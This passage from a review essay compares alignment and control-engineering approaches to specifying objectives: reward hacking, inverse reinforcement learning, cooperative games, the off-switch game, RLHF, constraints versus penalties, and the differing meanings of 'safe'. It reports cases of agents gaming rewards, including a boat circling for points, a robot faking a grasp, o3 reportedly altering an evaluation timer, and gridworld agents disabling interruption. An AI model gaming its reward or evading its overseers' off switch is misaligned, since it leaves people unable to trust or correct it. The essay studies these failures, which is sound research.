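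The reply is convincing for an agent with fixed permissions, such as one that can pay only approved suppliers. It is weaker for a model that the public can use for almost anything, since limiting its uses would remove much of its value. Capable agents also make the probabilities less reliable. Engineers estimate how often a backup fails on the assumption that the machine is not looking for the backup's weak points. The simulated pedestrian, however, found the gap in the scanner because it was rewarded for doing so. If a backup prevented an agent from earning reward, the agent might find such gaps without being trained to. A backup that fails once in 80 ordinary demands could then fail far more often, because the agent would keep returning to the cases that the backup does not cover.

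## Learning the objective from people

Alignment researchers have concentrated on improving the reward function instead of adding more protection around an agent with a flawed one. Many of them doubt that anyone can write a good reward function by hand, so they have developed ways for a machine to learn its objective from people.

### A boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example of a bad reward function. Researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire,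 crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

The learning algorithm worked correctly, but the reward function was misspecified, meaning that it did not match what the designers wanted. Exploiting such a mismatch is called reward hacking. DeepMind (2020) describes the target points as a shaping reward, a reward given along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning that each position has a score and the agent earns the change in score when it moves. Leaving discounting aside, a boat that gained 5 points by moving forward would lose them on the way back, so circling would earn nothing.

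That remedy works only if the designers can write down the final goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that they usually cannot, so the agent maximises an approximation, or proxy, instead.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identifies which reward functions make an observed policy optimal and gives three algorithms for the problem.

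Usually many reward functions fit a person's demonstrations. Suppose an office worker steers the delivery robot by hand and always takes the longer of two corridors. She may want to avoid disturbing the people in the shorter one, or she may dislike its thick carpet. Either preference would explain her route, and so would a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every route equally good. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. For one class of problems, they show that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can identify it. If the worker took the shorter corridor once the carpet had been removed, the robot could rule out that she had been avoiding the people there.

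### Teaching as part of the task

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two further problems. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee should learn to bring her coffee, but a robot that copied her reward function would try to get coffee for itself. Second, someone who makes coffee efficiently is not teaching well, because she never shows the robot where the spare supplies are.

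Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game for two players, a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot therefore benefits from learning about the reward, and the person benefits from teaching the robot.

In the paper's example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. With a paperclip worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, making one of each is better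 whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. Demonstrations designed to teach did better than expert demonstrations on every measure, although a program gave the demonstrations instead of a person.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaced the assumption that people are perfectly rational with a model from cognitive science in which they usually choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes. A simulated person and robot had to cook one of four recipes, and only the person knew which. When the person was fairly reliable, the pair cooked the right meal 97 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent with standard inverse reinforcement learning. When the person was very erratic, the figures fell to 29 and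 24 per cent. In a simpler version with two recipes, when the person waited, the robot inferred that she wanted soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach.

These games are small, and solving them takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) made larger games solvable but described the field as "still far from" handling the real world.

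### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers often write a reward function, and it contains useful information even if it is wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats it as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice tests a robot on grass and dirt and rewards it for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The robot later comes across lava, which her reward function does not mention, and it may drive straight through if it optimizes the function as written.

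The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in training:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward earned in training),

where β measures how good the designer is at the job. Alice would hardly have penalised grass if she liked it, because the robot would then have behaved badly in her tests. The robot can therefore be fairly sure about grass. But her tests contained no lava, so the robot would have behaved the same way in them whether she hated lava or didn't mind it, and her reward function is no evidence either way. Suppose the robot gives each possibility a probability of one half, and that crossing lava costs 100 if she hates it and nothing otherwise. The expected cost of crossing is 50, so a detour that costs 5 is better. The team's robots were more cautious still, using risk-averse planning to avoid places where the reward was uncertain.

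One way to approximate the calculation is to work out how the robot would behave in training under the written reward, treat that behaviour as β demonstrations, and apply inverse reinforcement learning. In small grid worlds, robots using this method did substantially better than robots that optimised the written reward directly, even when the designer had built no lava detector. But the robot needs information about its training environments, and a cautious robot might also avoid harmless things that are new to it, such as a carpet.

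### The off-switch game

A robot that is unsure what people want may also have a reason to let them stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The person knows which value is correct, but the robot does not.

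- Acting yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average.
- Switching off yields 0.
- Deferring yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the person stops the action only when it would do harm.

The robot gains 4 by deferring, which is the expected harm the person prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot considers both good and bad outcomes possible.

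The result depends on the person's decision carrying information about whether the agent's action is good. In the DeepMind gridworld described earlier, the interruption came at random, so it carried no such information, and the agent earned more reward by disabling it.

People also make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring yields 8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e. With an error rate of 10 per cent, this is 6.8. If the error rate is above one third, deferring yields less than 4, and the robot does better to act without asking. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

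Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a person is less likely to err when more is at stake. If the person wrongly stopped the good action 27 per cent of the time and wrongly allowed the bad one 12 per cent of the time, deferring would still yield about 5.4.

Confidence weakens the result too. The table shows how reliable the person must be before a robot with the same two possible outcomes will defer:

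| Robot's probability that the action is good | Highest error rate at which it defers |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 2% |
| 100% | 0 |

Suppose the true probability is 80 per cent but the robot puts it at 99, and the person errs 5 per cent of the time. The robot acts without asking and averages 4, whereas deferring would average 7.4. If the robot puts the probability at 100 per cent, it expects to gain nothing by asking, even if the person never errs.

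The same calculation applies to a robot that has become confident about the reward by watching people for a long time. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites an objection of this kind, the "problem of fully updated deference". The robot's confidence does little harm if it has learned the right reward. But if the true reward was never among the possibilities it considered, the robot may become confident of a wrong one and stop deferring to people.

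Designers cannot solve this by making the robot extremely uncertain, because it would then choose badly when deciding which action to propose. In the paper's simulations, this problem got worse as the robot had more actions to choose from. The game also leaves out the value of the person's time. If the robot could learn about the reward elsewhere, it might disable the switch first and investigate afterwards. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, but still covers only a single decision.

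### Comparing short clips

Some behaviour, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot, is easy to recognise but hard to demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used an early form of RLHF. They asked people to compare pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent, and trained a reward model on their choices. People kept comparing new clips throughout training. The researchers assumed that people answered at random a tenth of the time, so the reward model never predicted a choice with more than 95 per cent confidence.

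The first tests were on simulated robots and Atari games. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight robotics tasks. In one, a four-legged robot did better with human feedback than with simulated feedback based on the true reward, apparently because people were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The seven Atari games were harder. Even with 5,500 comparisons, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

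The one-legged robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the same task, and the resulting backflip was less elegant.

### Robotics researchers in alignment

The basic idea was older, and part of it came from robotics. Christiano and colleagues say that they followed the approach of Akrour and others, who had published on learning from preferences since 2011, and that their main contribution was scaling it up. They also cite a 2011 experiment, presented at a rehabilitation robotics conference, in which people trained a prosthesis controller. Their method for choosing which clips to show people resembles one that Daniel and others presented at Robotics: Science and Systems in 2014.

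Researchers' careers show the same overlap. In 2013, Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa published a method for making robot movements easy for people to read. Three years later, at the University of California, Berkeley, Dragan co-wrote both the CIRL and off-switch papers. The CIRL paper compares its teaching demonstrations to her earlier work with Srinivasa. Pieter Abbeel had worked on robots that learn from demonstrations since at least 2004, and by the time of the off-switch paper he was also at OpenAI. Jaime Fisac's research topics moved in the other direction. After leading the cooking study, he co-wrote the 2023 review of safety filters that connects barrier functions with reachability.

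These examples fit the citation map, where the reward-learning clusters lay within human-robot interaction. They also show that some alignment ideas began in robotics. Fisac and colleagues expected that better coordination between robots and their users would help solve the general alignment problem.

### When the learned reward is wrong

A learned reward function is still a proxy, and an agent can exploit its errors. In over-optimisation, the agent's score on the reward model keeps rising while its real performance stops improving or gets worse. Christiano and colleagues saw a version of this when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the reward model sometimes learned to penalise losing points but not to reward scoring, so the agent kept the ball in play indefinitely. Collecting new comparisons during training helps because people see the new behaviour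 and can rate it lower.

People can mark down an agent's bad behavior only if they notice it. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added lines to the image to help people judge depth. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on demonstrations as well as people's comparisons of its behavior. The agent beat an imitation method in seven of nine games, but they still reported reward hacking.

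Newer systems have the same problem. Longterm Wiki's *Reward Hacking*, last updated in January 2026, reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found reward hacking in 1 to 2 per cent of task attempts by OpenAI's o3. Sometimes the model altered the timer used in its evaluation. The rate was reportedly 43 times higher when the model could see the scoring function. These figures come from a machine-written summary, so they are weaker evidence than METR's own data. They also concern test scores, so they do not show how often models exploit a reward model learned from people.

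### Human feedback returns to robotics

Since ChatGPT's release, robotics researchers have begun to borrow from alignment in turn. *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) proposes three stages for training a robot: safe exploration, "safety value alignment" and safe collaboration. It cites ChatGPT's use of human feedback as a model for two-way communication between people and robots. The paper does not test the full framework.

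*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers tests with real people of robots that learn from human feedback. Its 20 publications, selected from 199 records from 2020 to 2025, include work on mobile robots, assistive arms and factory robots. Many teams trained the robot in simulation, then refined it with human feedback. At least ten of the studies had fewer than 25 participants, and the larger ones did not recruit the people who would eventually use the robots. Only one study measured trust and only one measured perceived safety. The review left out studies that measured effects on only the robot or only the person, so it understates how much work exists.

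Coroiu and colleagues also ran a virtual reality experiment in which 44 people sorted crates while a humanoid robot delivered and collected them. Participants rated whether the robot kept enough distance from others. Some could give a rating whenever they liked, while the rest were prompted after every third crate. Prompted participants gave more ratings, about nine each instead of five, and 93 per cent of their ratings were positive, compared with 78 per cent in the other group. But the voluntary ratings much more closely matched people's later answers about how safe they had felt.

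The size of that difference is uncertain, and the prompts may have encouraged approval because they appeared just as a task was finished. The experiment also did not train a robot on the ratings. Still, it suggests a problem for RLHF on robots, because a reward model trained on prompted ratings could learn that people are comfortable with a robot that frightens them. Waiting for people to volunteer feedback also has a drawback, since the researchers had to exclude four participants who never gave any.

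## Are constraints easier to get right than objectives?

A reward function learned from people can still be wrong, so control engineers usually ask people for constraints, which are simpler to state. People can't describe everything they want from an office delivery robot, but they can say that it must not run into anyone. Alignment researchers doubt that constraints avoid the difficulty of specifying what people want, because someone still has to list the failures the robot must avoid.

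### Testing the argument for constraints

A failure set is shorter than a full account of human wishes. Ray and colleagues add that a safety requirement usually has a point at which it is satisfied. If half a metre of clearance is enough, a robot that keeps three metres away is not usefully safer. But a failure set is short partly because it leaves out the task. In an experiment in *RLVP* (2026), agents trained only on a penalty completed no tasks with any random seed. Designers therefore need an objective as well, and any mistakes in it remain.

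Constraints are also easier to check. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that a stated limit is either met or not, so outsiders can test it. They can also see when the limit is raised, whereas lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning. This is a good reason to prefer constraints, but it does not show that the list of constraints is complete. A tester can confirm that the robot keeps half a metre from people without learning what else it should avoid.

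The claim that constraints stay the same across tasks is partly true. Ray and colleagues conjecture that a learned rule against striking people will transfer to new tasks better than a learned reward for assembling a particular product. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how this could happen. Suppose one route earns 10 and another earns 9, but experts always take the second. A robot learning from them could infer either a ban on the first route or a penalty of 1.5 for using it. If the second route later earns only 8, a robot that inferred the ban still takes it, while one that inferred the penalty switches to the first, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty.

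The ban is better only if the first route really is unacceptable. Many limits also change with the circumstances. Although the rule "do not hit anyone" applies everywhere, the same survey notes that the safe distance between merging cars depends on their speed, the traffic and the weather.

A constraint also permits every harm it does not mention, as with the robot parked across a fire exit. Alignment researchers add that a stronger learning algorithm is more likely to find such harms. Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 by pushing through a crowd, 9 by propping open a fire door and 7 on the ordinary route. The designer forbids the crowd but has not thought of the door. A weak learning algorithm may never try the door, so it settles for 7 and looks safe. A stronger one finds the door and earns 9. The ban on crowds was correct, but it led the stronger algorithm to another harm. (The algorithm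 looks for such harms only when they pay. Others can still happen by accident.)

Allowing only approved routes would block the fire door, but it would also block useful routes that nobody approved. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that constraints may only move the alignment problem from objectives to constraints. They reply that techniques for learning rewards from people can also learn costs. This helps, but the system could still learn the wrong costs.

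### Is a constraint only a penalty?

If a constraint were just another way to write a penalty, it would be no easier to get right than the rest of the reward. In some cases, there is mathematical support for treating constraints as penalties. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the highest reward achievable within a limit on expected cost equals the optimal value of the penalized problem when the penalties are chosen optimally. Their theorem requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that keeps every expected cost strictly below its limit.

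The proof works because policies can be mixed. A policy determines how often the agent takes each action in each state, and for any weighted average of two such sets of frequencies, there is a policy that produces it. The delivery robot earlier mixed its fast route (10 points and 0.4 collisions per trip) with its slow one (6 points and none).

The equivalence can fail if the robot can't mix routes. Suppose it must always use the same route, the limit is 0.1 collisions per trip, and a third route earns 6.5 and causes exactly 0.1. The third route is now the best within the limit, but no fine makes the robot choose it. The fast route scores highest with a fine below 10 per collision, and the slow route with a fine above 10. At exactly 10, those two both score 6 and the third scores 5.5. A robot that can mix doesn't need the third route, because it earns 7 by going fast on a quarter of its trips.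 Ramirez and colleagues use a different example to prove that the equivalence can fail without mixing, and argue that this applies to much of deep learning.

Even when the theorem applies, a fixed penalty may not pick out the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that monitors two regions, A and B, from a base. From the base it must go to A or B, and from either region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. If it chooses by coin toss at every step, it achieves this by spending a third of its time in each region and a third at the base.

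Now suppose each step at the base is worth 1 and the designer chooses the value of a step in A or B:

- If A and B have different values, the agent has no reason to visit the less valuable one.
- If both are worth more than 1, it settles in one of them for ever.
- If both are worth less than 1, it returns to the base every second step, which leaves too little time for the regions.
- If both are worth exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer the right one.

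Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by adjusting the values while the agent works, so a neglected region becomes more valuable until the agent goes there. They prove that the agent then meets its requirements in the long run. But the agent's reward now depends on what it has already done, so the penalty is no longer fixed.

The equivalence can also fail when the constraint must hold for a whole range of possible dynamics, according to *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025). *CSPO* (2026) notes that a smooth penalty on the excess usually matches a constraint exactly only if its coefficient is infinite. If the delivery robot's fine is 100 times the square of its excess collisions, it does best by exceeding the limit by 0.05 collisions per trip. With a coefficient of 1,000, it still exceeds the limit by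 0.005.

A hard state constraint is stricter because it forbids certain states outright. Suppose a shortcut gains the robot 2 points and ends in a crash one time in 1,000. A crash penalty deters the robot only if the penalty is above 2,000. If the crash happens one time in a million, the penalty must be above 2 million, so the designer needs to know the odds in advance. The designer can instead write the ban as a limit of zero on expected crashes, but no policy can go below that limit, so the theorem of Paternain and colleagues does not apply as stated.

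Enforcing a hard constraint also takes more than a change to the reward. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a study of heating and cooling control, compares penalties with a kind of safety filter. The filter applies at every step, but it is only as reliable as its model's predictions.

### A correct limit on a poor measurement

A constraint can be right and still fail because the system measures the wrong quantity. Suppose an office lets a software agent spend up to £1,000 a year on design tools. The payment system blocks any purchase that would take the total charged so far above £1,000. The agent signs up for eight tools, each costing £120 a month on a one-year contract. The first payments come to £960, so every purchase passes the check, but the office is now committed to paying £11,520 over the year.

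The limit was correct, but the system counted only charges already made, and the agent had an incentive to exploit this. A tool with a one-off price of £900 looked more than seven times as expensive as a subscription that would cost £1,440 in total.

Control engineers would recognise this as the braking problem. The account is not overdrawn when the agent signs, but the overspending is already unavoidable. The remedy is to include future payments in the state, as the robot's barrier function includes its stopping distance:

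h = 1,000 − money paid − money owed.

One subscription would make h equal to −£440, so a filter would refuse it. If the office could cancel after two payments, h would be £760 and the filter could allow it. But the filter then works only if a program reads the contracts correctly. *RLVP* recommends that penalties target concrete actions that a program can verify, not proxies. Here, that might mean forbidding any contract longer than a month, which would be cruder but harder to get around.

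### The dispute over safe exploration

Researchers also disagree about whose accidents safe reinforcement learning prevents. They debated this on an online alignment forum in late 2019 and early 2020, soon after OpenAI released Safety Gym. In a post called "Exploring safe exploration", the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger objected to defining the subject as avoiding accidental mistakes. An accident can mean a failure that the engineer did not intend or one that the agent did not intend, and the second meaning makes sense only if the agent has goals of its own. Hubinger argued that preventing the second kind makes an agent more capable, not safer, because an agent with a bad goal would pursue it more reliably.

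Hubinger proposed a different definition, based on the distinction between exploring within one attempt at a task and exploring across attempts. An agent in a maze may look around because this helps it finish the current attempt. A training algorithm may also make an agent try things, such as crashing a car, that spoil the current attempt but provide data for later ones. Hubinger thought that safe exploration research was about reducing the harm from the second kind. He also worried that an agent with the wrong goal would explore only to get better at reaching that goal. If it had learned to head for a green arrow instead of the end of the maze, it would not check which of the two its designers wanted.

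The researcher whose definition he had criticised replied that he was only describing how people in machine learning used the term. He agreed that this usage made little sense for very powerful systems, but it works for a self-driving car, because engineers know what a collision is and can use that knowledge during training. He did not think any algorithm in Safety Gym, or in four related papers he had cited, improved exploration from the agent's point of view rather than the engineer's.

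The reply seems right about existing methods. In Safety Gym, the designer decides what counts as a cost. Hubinger said he would generally treat constraints as part of the objective, specified slightly differently. Safe reinforcement learning therefore addresses accidents as the designer defines them, and it cannot correct a mistake in that definition. A researcher who had worked on Safety Gym added that it may be unclear what counts as an accident. A robot arm should not crash into a table, but people would also like it to avoid movements that cause extra wear.

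### Learning constraints from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers constraints from the behaviour of experts who respect them. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this method, unlike inverse reinforcement learning, assumes the reward is known. The method first trains a policy without constraints. If the policy goes somewhere the experts avoid, the method marks that place as forbidden and trains again, repeating this until the policy matches the demonstrations.

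Liu and colleagues describe an early method by Scobee and Sastry, which assumes that experts choose among the allowed routes with probabilities proportional to e^reward. Suppose two routes have rewards of 10 and 9. An expert allowed to take either would choose the second about 27 per cent of the time, so the probability of choosing it in five demonstrations in a row would be about 1 in 700. If the first route is forbidden, that probability is 1, so a ban is a much better explanation of five such demonstrations.

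Many sets of constraints could explain the same demonstrations, including one that forbids everything the experts did not do. The method therefore builds a small set of forbidden states one at a time. Malik and colleagues later used a neural network to estimate whether each action is allowed, which makes the approach practical for continuous movements. Their version also favours few constraints, but it can misclassify safe states that both the experts and the learning policy visit.

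The assumption that the reward is known is a serious weakness. If the robot's reward counts only time, and the office worker avoids a corridor because of a mild dislike of carpet, the program may wrongly conclude that the corridor is forbidden.

Control engineers work on the same problem. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023) infers constraints with straight boundaries. To compare methods, Liu, Luo and colleagues designed the constraints themselves and trained agents to serve as the experts (*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). Such tests can show whether a method recovers a known constraint, but not how well it would learn from people.

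### Telling a robot what to avoid

People can also state a constraint when it becomes relevant. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that starts with a map of walls and obstacles and adds to its failure set from commands such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A vision-language model draws a box around the object in the camera image. The robot projects the box onto the floor, adds that area to the failure set and updates its reachability calculation, starting from the previous solution to save time.

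The researchers compared four designs in two simulated homes, one with an exercise area and one with an expensive rug. Only the robot that combined the spoken constraint with a safety filter avoided both the ordinary obstacles and the area named in the command. The filter was active for 24 per cent of the time in the first home and 62 per cent in the second. A planner that received the same command but had no filter collided in the first home and drove over the rug in the second. On a real robot, the full system went around the caution tape and reached its goal in 26 seconds, while a planner that had no information about the tape went through it and took 18 seconds.

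The wording of the command made a large difference. The robot marked an area 0.83 times the real size when told to avoid the "floormat and weights", but an area four times too large, covering most of the room, when told to avoid the "exercise station". Timing also mattered because the update took three seconds in one test, and a command given 12 seconds into the run came too late for the robot to avoid the area completely.

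Reachability protects only the area that the vision model marks, so the robot could still drive over a part of the rug that the model missed. The system also only adds constraints, so someone who rolled up the rug could not tell the robot that the floor was now free.

### Which harms suit which approach

Constraints are easier to get right when people can recognise a harm more easily than they can describe good behaviour. Hitting a person is a clear case, because it is nearly always wrong and sensors can detect how close the robot is. Other harms call for different treatment:

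| Harm | Suitable approach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a person | Hard state constraint | Needs a good model and reliable sensors |
| Using too much energy in a month | Limit on the average | Allows some bad days |
| Wear, noise and small delays | Penalty in the reward | Someone must decide how much each one matters |
| Driving over a particular rug | Constraint stated by the owner | The command may be vague or late |
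| Doing the wrong task well | Objective learned from people | The robot may learn the wrong objective |

Harms that nobody has listed are the hardest to prevent. If the job is narrow, limiting the agent to a list of approved actions can block many of them. If the job is broader, making the agent uncertain about its objective, as in inverse reward design, at least gives it a reason to be careful with unfamiliar things.

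For some harms, a constraint is no easier to write than an objective. Ray and colleagues want question-answering systems to avoid misleading people about medical emergencies. That prohibition is easy to state, but a program that enforced it would have to identify misleading answers, which takes much of the same medical knowledge as giving good ones.

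## The same words with different meanings

The argument over safe exploration was partly about the word "accident", which can mean an outcome the engineer didn't intend or one the agent didn't intend. Robotics and alignment researchers share much of their vocabulary, and even within one field a word like "safe" can have several technical meanings.

### A paper that used "safe" 34 times

A contributor to the Alignment Forum counted 34 uses of "safe" and "safety" in the machine learning paper "Safe Policy Learning from Observations", but still had no clear idea what property the paper was about. Its introduction calls the term ambiguous and cites a survey by García and Fernández. The contributor read the survey and concluded that "safe" meant avoiding injuries and deaths in places like factories and streets, and noticed that it did not deal with existential risk, the possibility that AI could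 destroy humanity.

The 2020 version of *Constrained Policy Improvement for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, by Sarafian, Tamar and Kraus, presents a method for improving on recorded behaviour while limiting the risk of making it worse. The paper mentions self-driving cars as a motivation, but it tests the method on Atari games and a simple gambling problem. In the gambling problem, it calls an update safe if the new policy has lower regret than the old one. Regret is the expected reward that a policy loses by not always choosing the best action.

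Suppose the delivery robot takes the faster of two corridors on 90 per cent of its trips. A program compares the corridors using a few recorded trips and has an 85 per cent chance of ranking them correctly. If the robot then always takes the corridor that looks faster, it has only an 85 per cent chance of choosing the faster one, which is worse than before. Sarafian and colleagues instead limit how far each action's probability can change, for example to between half and one and a half times its old value. The robot then takes the faster corridor on 95 per cent of trips if the ranking is right and 85 per cent if it is wrong, which averages 93.5 per cent.

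This update is safe in the paper's sense even if the faster corridor is full of people. The published version no longer has "safe" in its title or abstract, though the word remains in the main text.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet Des Combes, 2019) also uses this meaning. Its method trains a new policy with a guarantee that it will do no worse than the old one that produced the data, and falls back on the old policy where the data leave too much uncertainty.

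Other papers about learning from recorded behaviour use "safe" differently. In *ConBaT* (2023), which also has "safe policy learning" in its title, a demonstration is safe if it obeys the safety constraints at every time step. In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017), a policy is safe if its probability of reaching an unsafe state is below a chosen limit. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), "safe" refers to the risk of human extinction. Cohen and Hutter reject six arguments that an advanced algorithm trained to imitate people would pose that risk.

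One robot can be safe by some of these definitions and unsafe by others. Suppose a robot learns from a human driver who passes too close to someone on 15 trips in every 100. The robot does so just as often but delivers slightly faster, and its reward counts only speed. It is safe as Laroche and colleagues use the word, but unsafe by the standard in *ConBaT*. It is safe under a probability limit of 20 per cent, but would become unsafe if the office manager lowered the limit to 10 per cent, even if its behaviour stayed the same. It is also safe in the sense that it poses no risk of human extinction.

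### Six words in four fields

Safety engineers usually start from physical harm. Wang and Englander's *IAA Report on AI Safety and Assurance*, from Johns Hopkins University, defines a safety-critical system as one "whose failure may result in injury, loss of life, or serious environmental damage". The table gives common meanings of six words, but individual papers often use the words differently.

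| Word | Standards bodies | Control theory | Machine learning | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The risk of harm is tolerable | The state never leaves a chosen set | The policy meets constraints, or does no worse than an old policy | The system causes no catastrophe |
| Robustness | The system keeps working despite faults and changed conditions | The proof holds for every disturbance within a bound | Performance survives altered or unfamiliar inputs | The intended goal persists in new situations |
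| Alignment | Usually the position of parts or sensors | Usually matching directions in a group of vehicles | Outputs fit people's preferences or instructions | The system tries to do what people want |
| Control | Measures that reduce a risk | Choosing inputs to steer a system | Choosing actions, often for a simulated robot | People can oversee, correct and stop the system |
| Verification | Evidence that a product meets its requirements | Proof that a model of the system has a property | Proof or tests that a network behaves correctly on a range of inputs | Checks that a system meets a safety specification |
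| Guarantee | A failure rate below a stated level | A proof that depends on a model of the dynamics | Often a bound that depends on the data | Sometimes a proof that depends on a model of the world |

"AI control" is also the name of an alignment research agenda that is unrelated to control theory.

### Specification, robustness and assurance

In September 2018, Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind proposed sorting technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. They considered these areas broad enough to be "a useful categorisation for ongoing and future research" (quoted in Vika, 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*).

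Francis Rhys Ward used the scheme in *A tale of two research communities* (University of York, 2020) to introduce safety engineers and alignment researchers to each other. Ward, who had worked at the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, a safety engineering group, explains that both communities say they work on AI safety. The engineers set requirements for current and near-term systems and collect evidence that the systems meet them. The alignment researchers study AI that could become smarter than people, and ask how to get machines "to want to do what we want them to do".

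Ward places the alignment problem under specification. Robustness covers how a system deals with disturbances in its surroundings, and assurance covers monitoring and controlling it in operation. He thinks the scheme could help people apply safety engineering to more powerful AI, but says the categories are not "cleanly disjoint".

Specification, robustness and assurance overlap in the delivery robot's safety filter. An engineer has to define the failure set (specification), set a bound on how slippery the floor might be (robustness), and build a monitor that overrides the robot's actions (assurance). These are all steps in designing one device, and a mistake in any of them could lead to a collision. Off switches are also hard to classify. They control a machine in operation, which suggests assurance, but Leike and colleagues treated their off-switch gridworld as a specification problem because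 the visible reward differed from what the designers wanted.

"Assurance" is ambiguous. Wang and Englander define it as "justified confidence that the system will perform as expected". CSET, the Georgetown centre behind the citation map discussed earlier, uses the same three categories as DeepMind but says that assurance is about whether human operators can easily analyse and understand a system. A relay that shuts down an unreadable neural network when it overheats would provide assurance in Ward's summary of the scheme, but would not make the network easier to understand. For Ward's former colleagues, assurance covered all of their work, including the evidence that a machine can cope with disturbances. If they read the scheme with that meaning, they would expect to find nearly all of their work under assurance, when much of it belongs under robustness.

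### What alignment papers try to align

Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, examined what researchers mean by alignment in the ACL Anthology, a large collection of papers on computational linguistics. They searched papers from 2022 to August 2025. Three master's students then read 790 titles and abstracts and judged that 497 of the papers were about alignment. This was difficult to judge at first. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the students' average agreement was 0.55 in a first batch of 50 papers and rose to 0.80 in a second batch, after they had discussed their differences.

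Dönmez and Falenska report the targets of alignment for 281 of the 497 papers, those that dealt only with text and had a social side. The most common label was "underspecified", which the students gave to 69 papers, about a quarter of the 281. Safety came next with 62, followed by many other targets, including cultural fit, personalisation, factual accuracy and, in one paper, humour. The share labelled "underspecified" among all 497 papers could be anywhere from 14 to 57 per cent, because the study does not report targets for the other 216.

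The students worked from titles and abstracts, so some of the 69 papers may state their target only in the full text. The study covers only one research community, and its keywords affected which papers it found. Still, Dönmez and Falenska read some of the papers more closely and found similar vagueness about whose values a system should follow and why. They describe "alignment" as a catch-all term.

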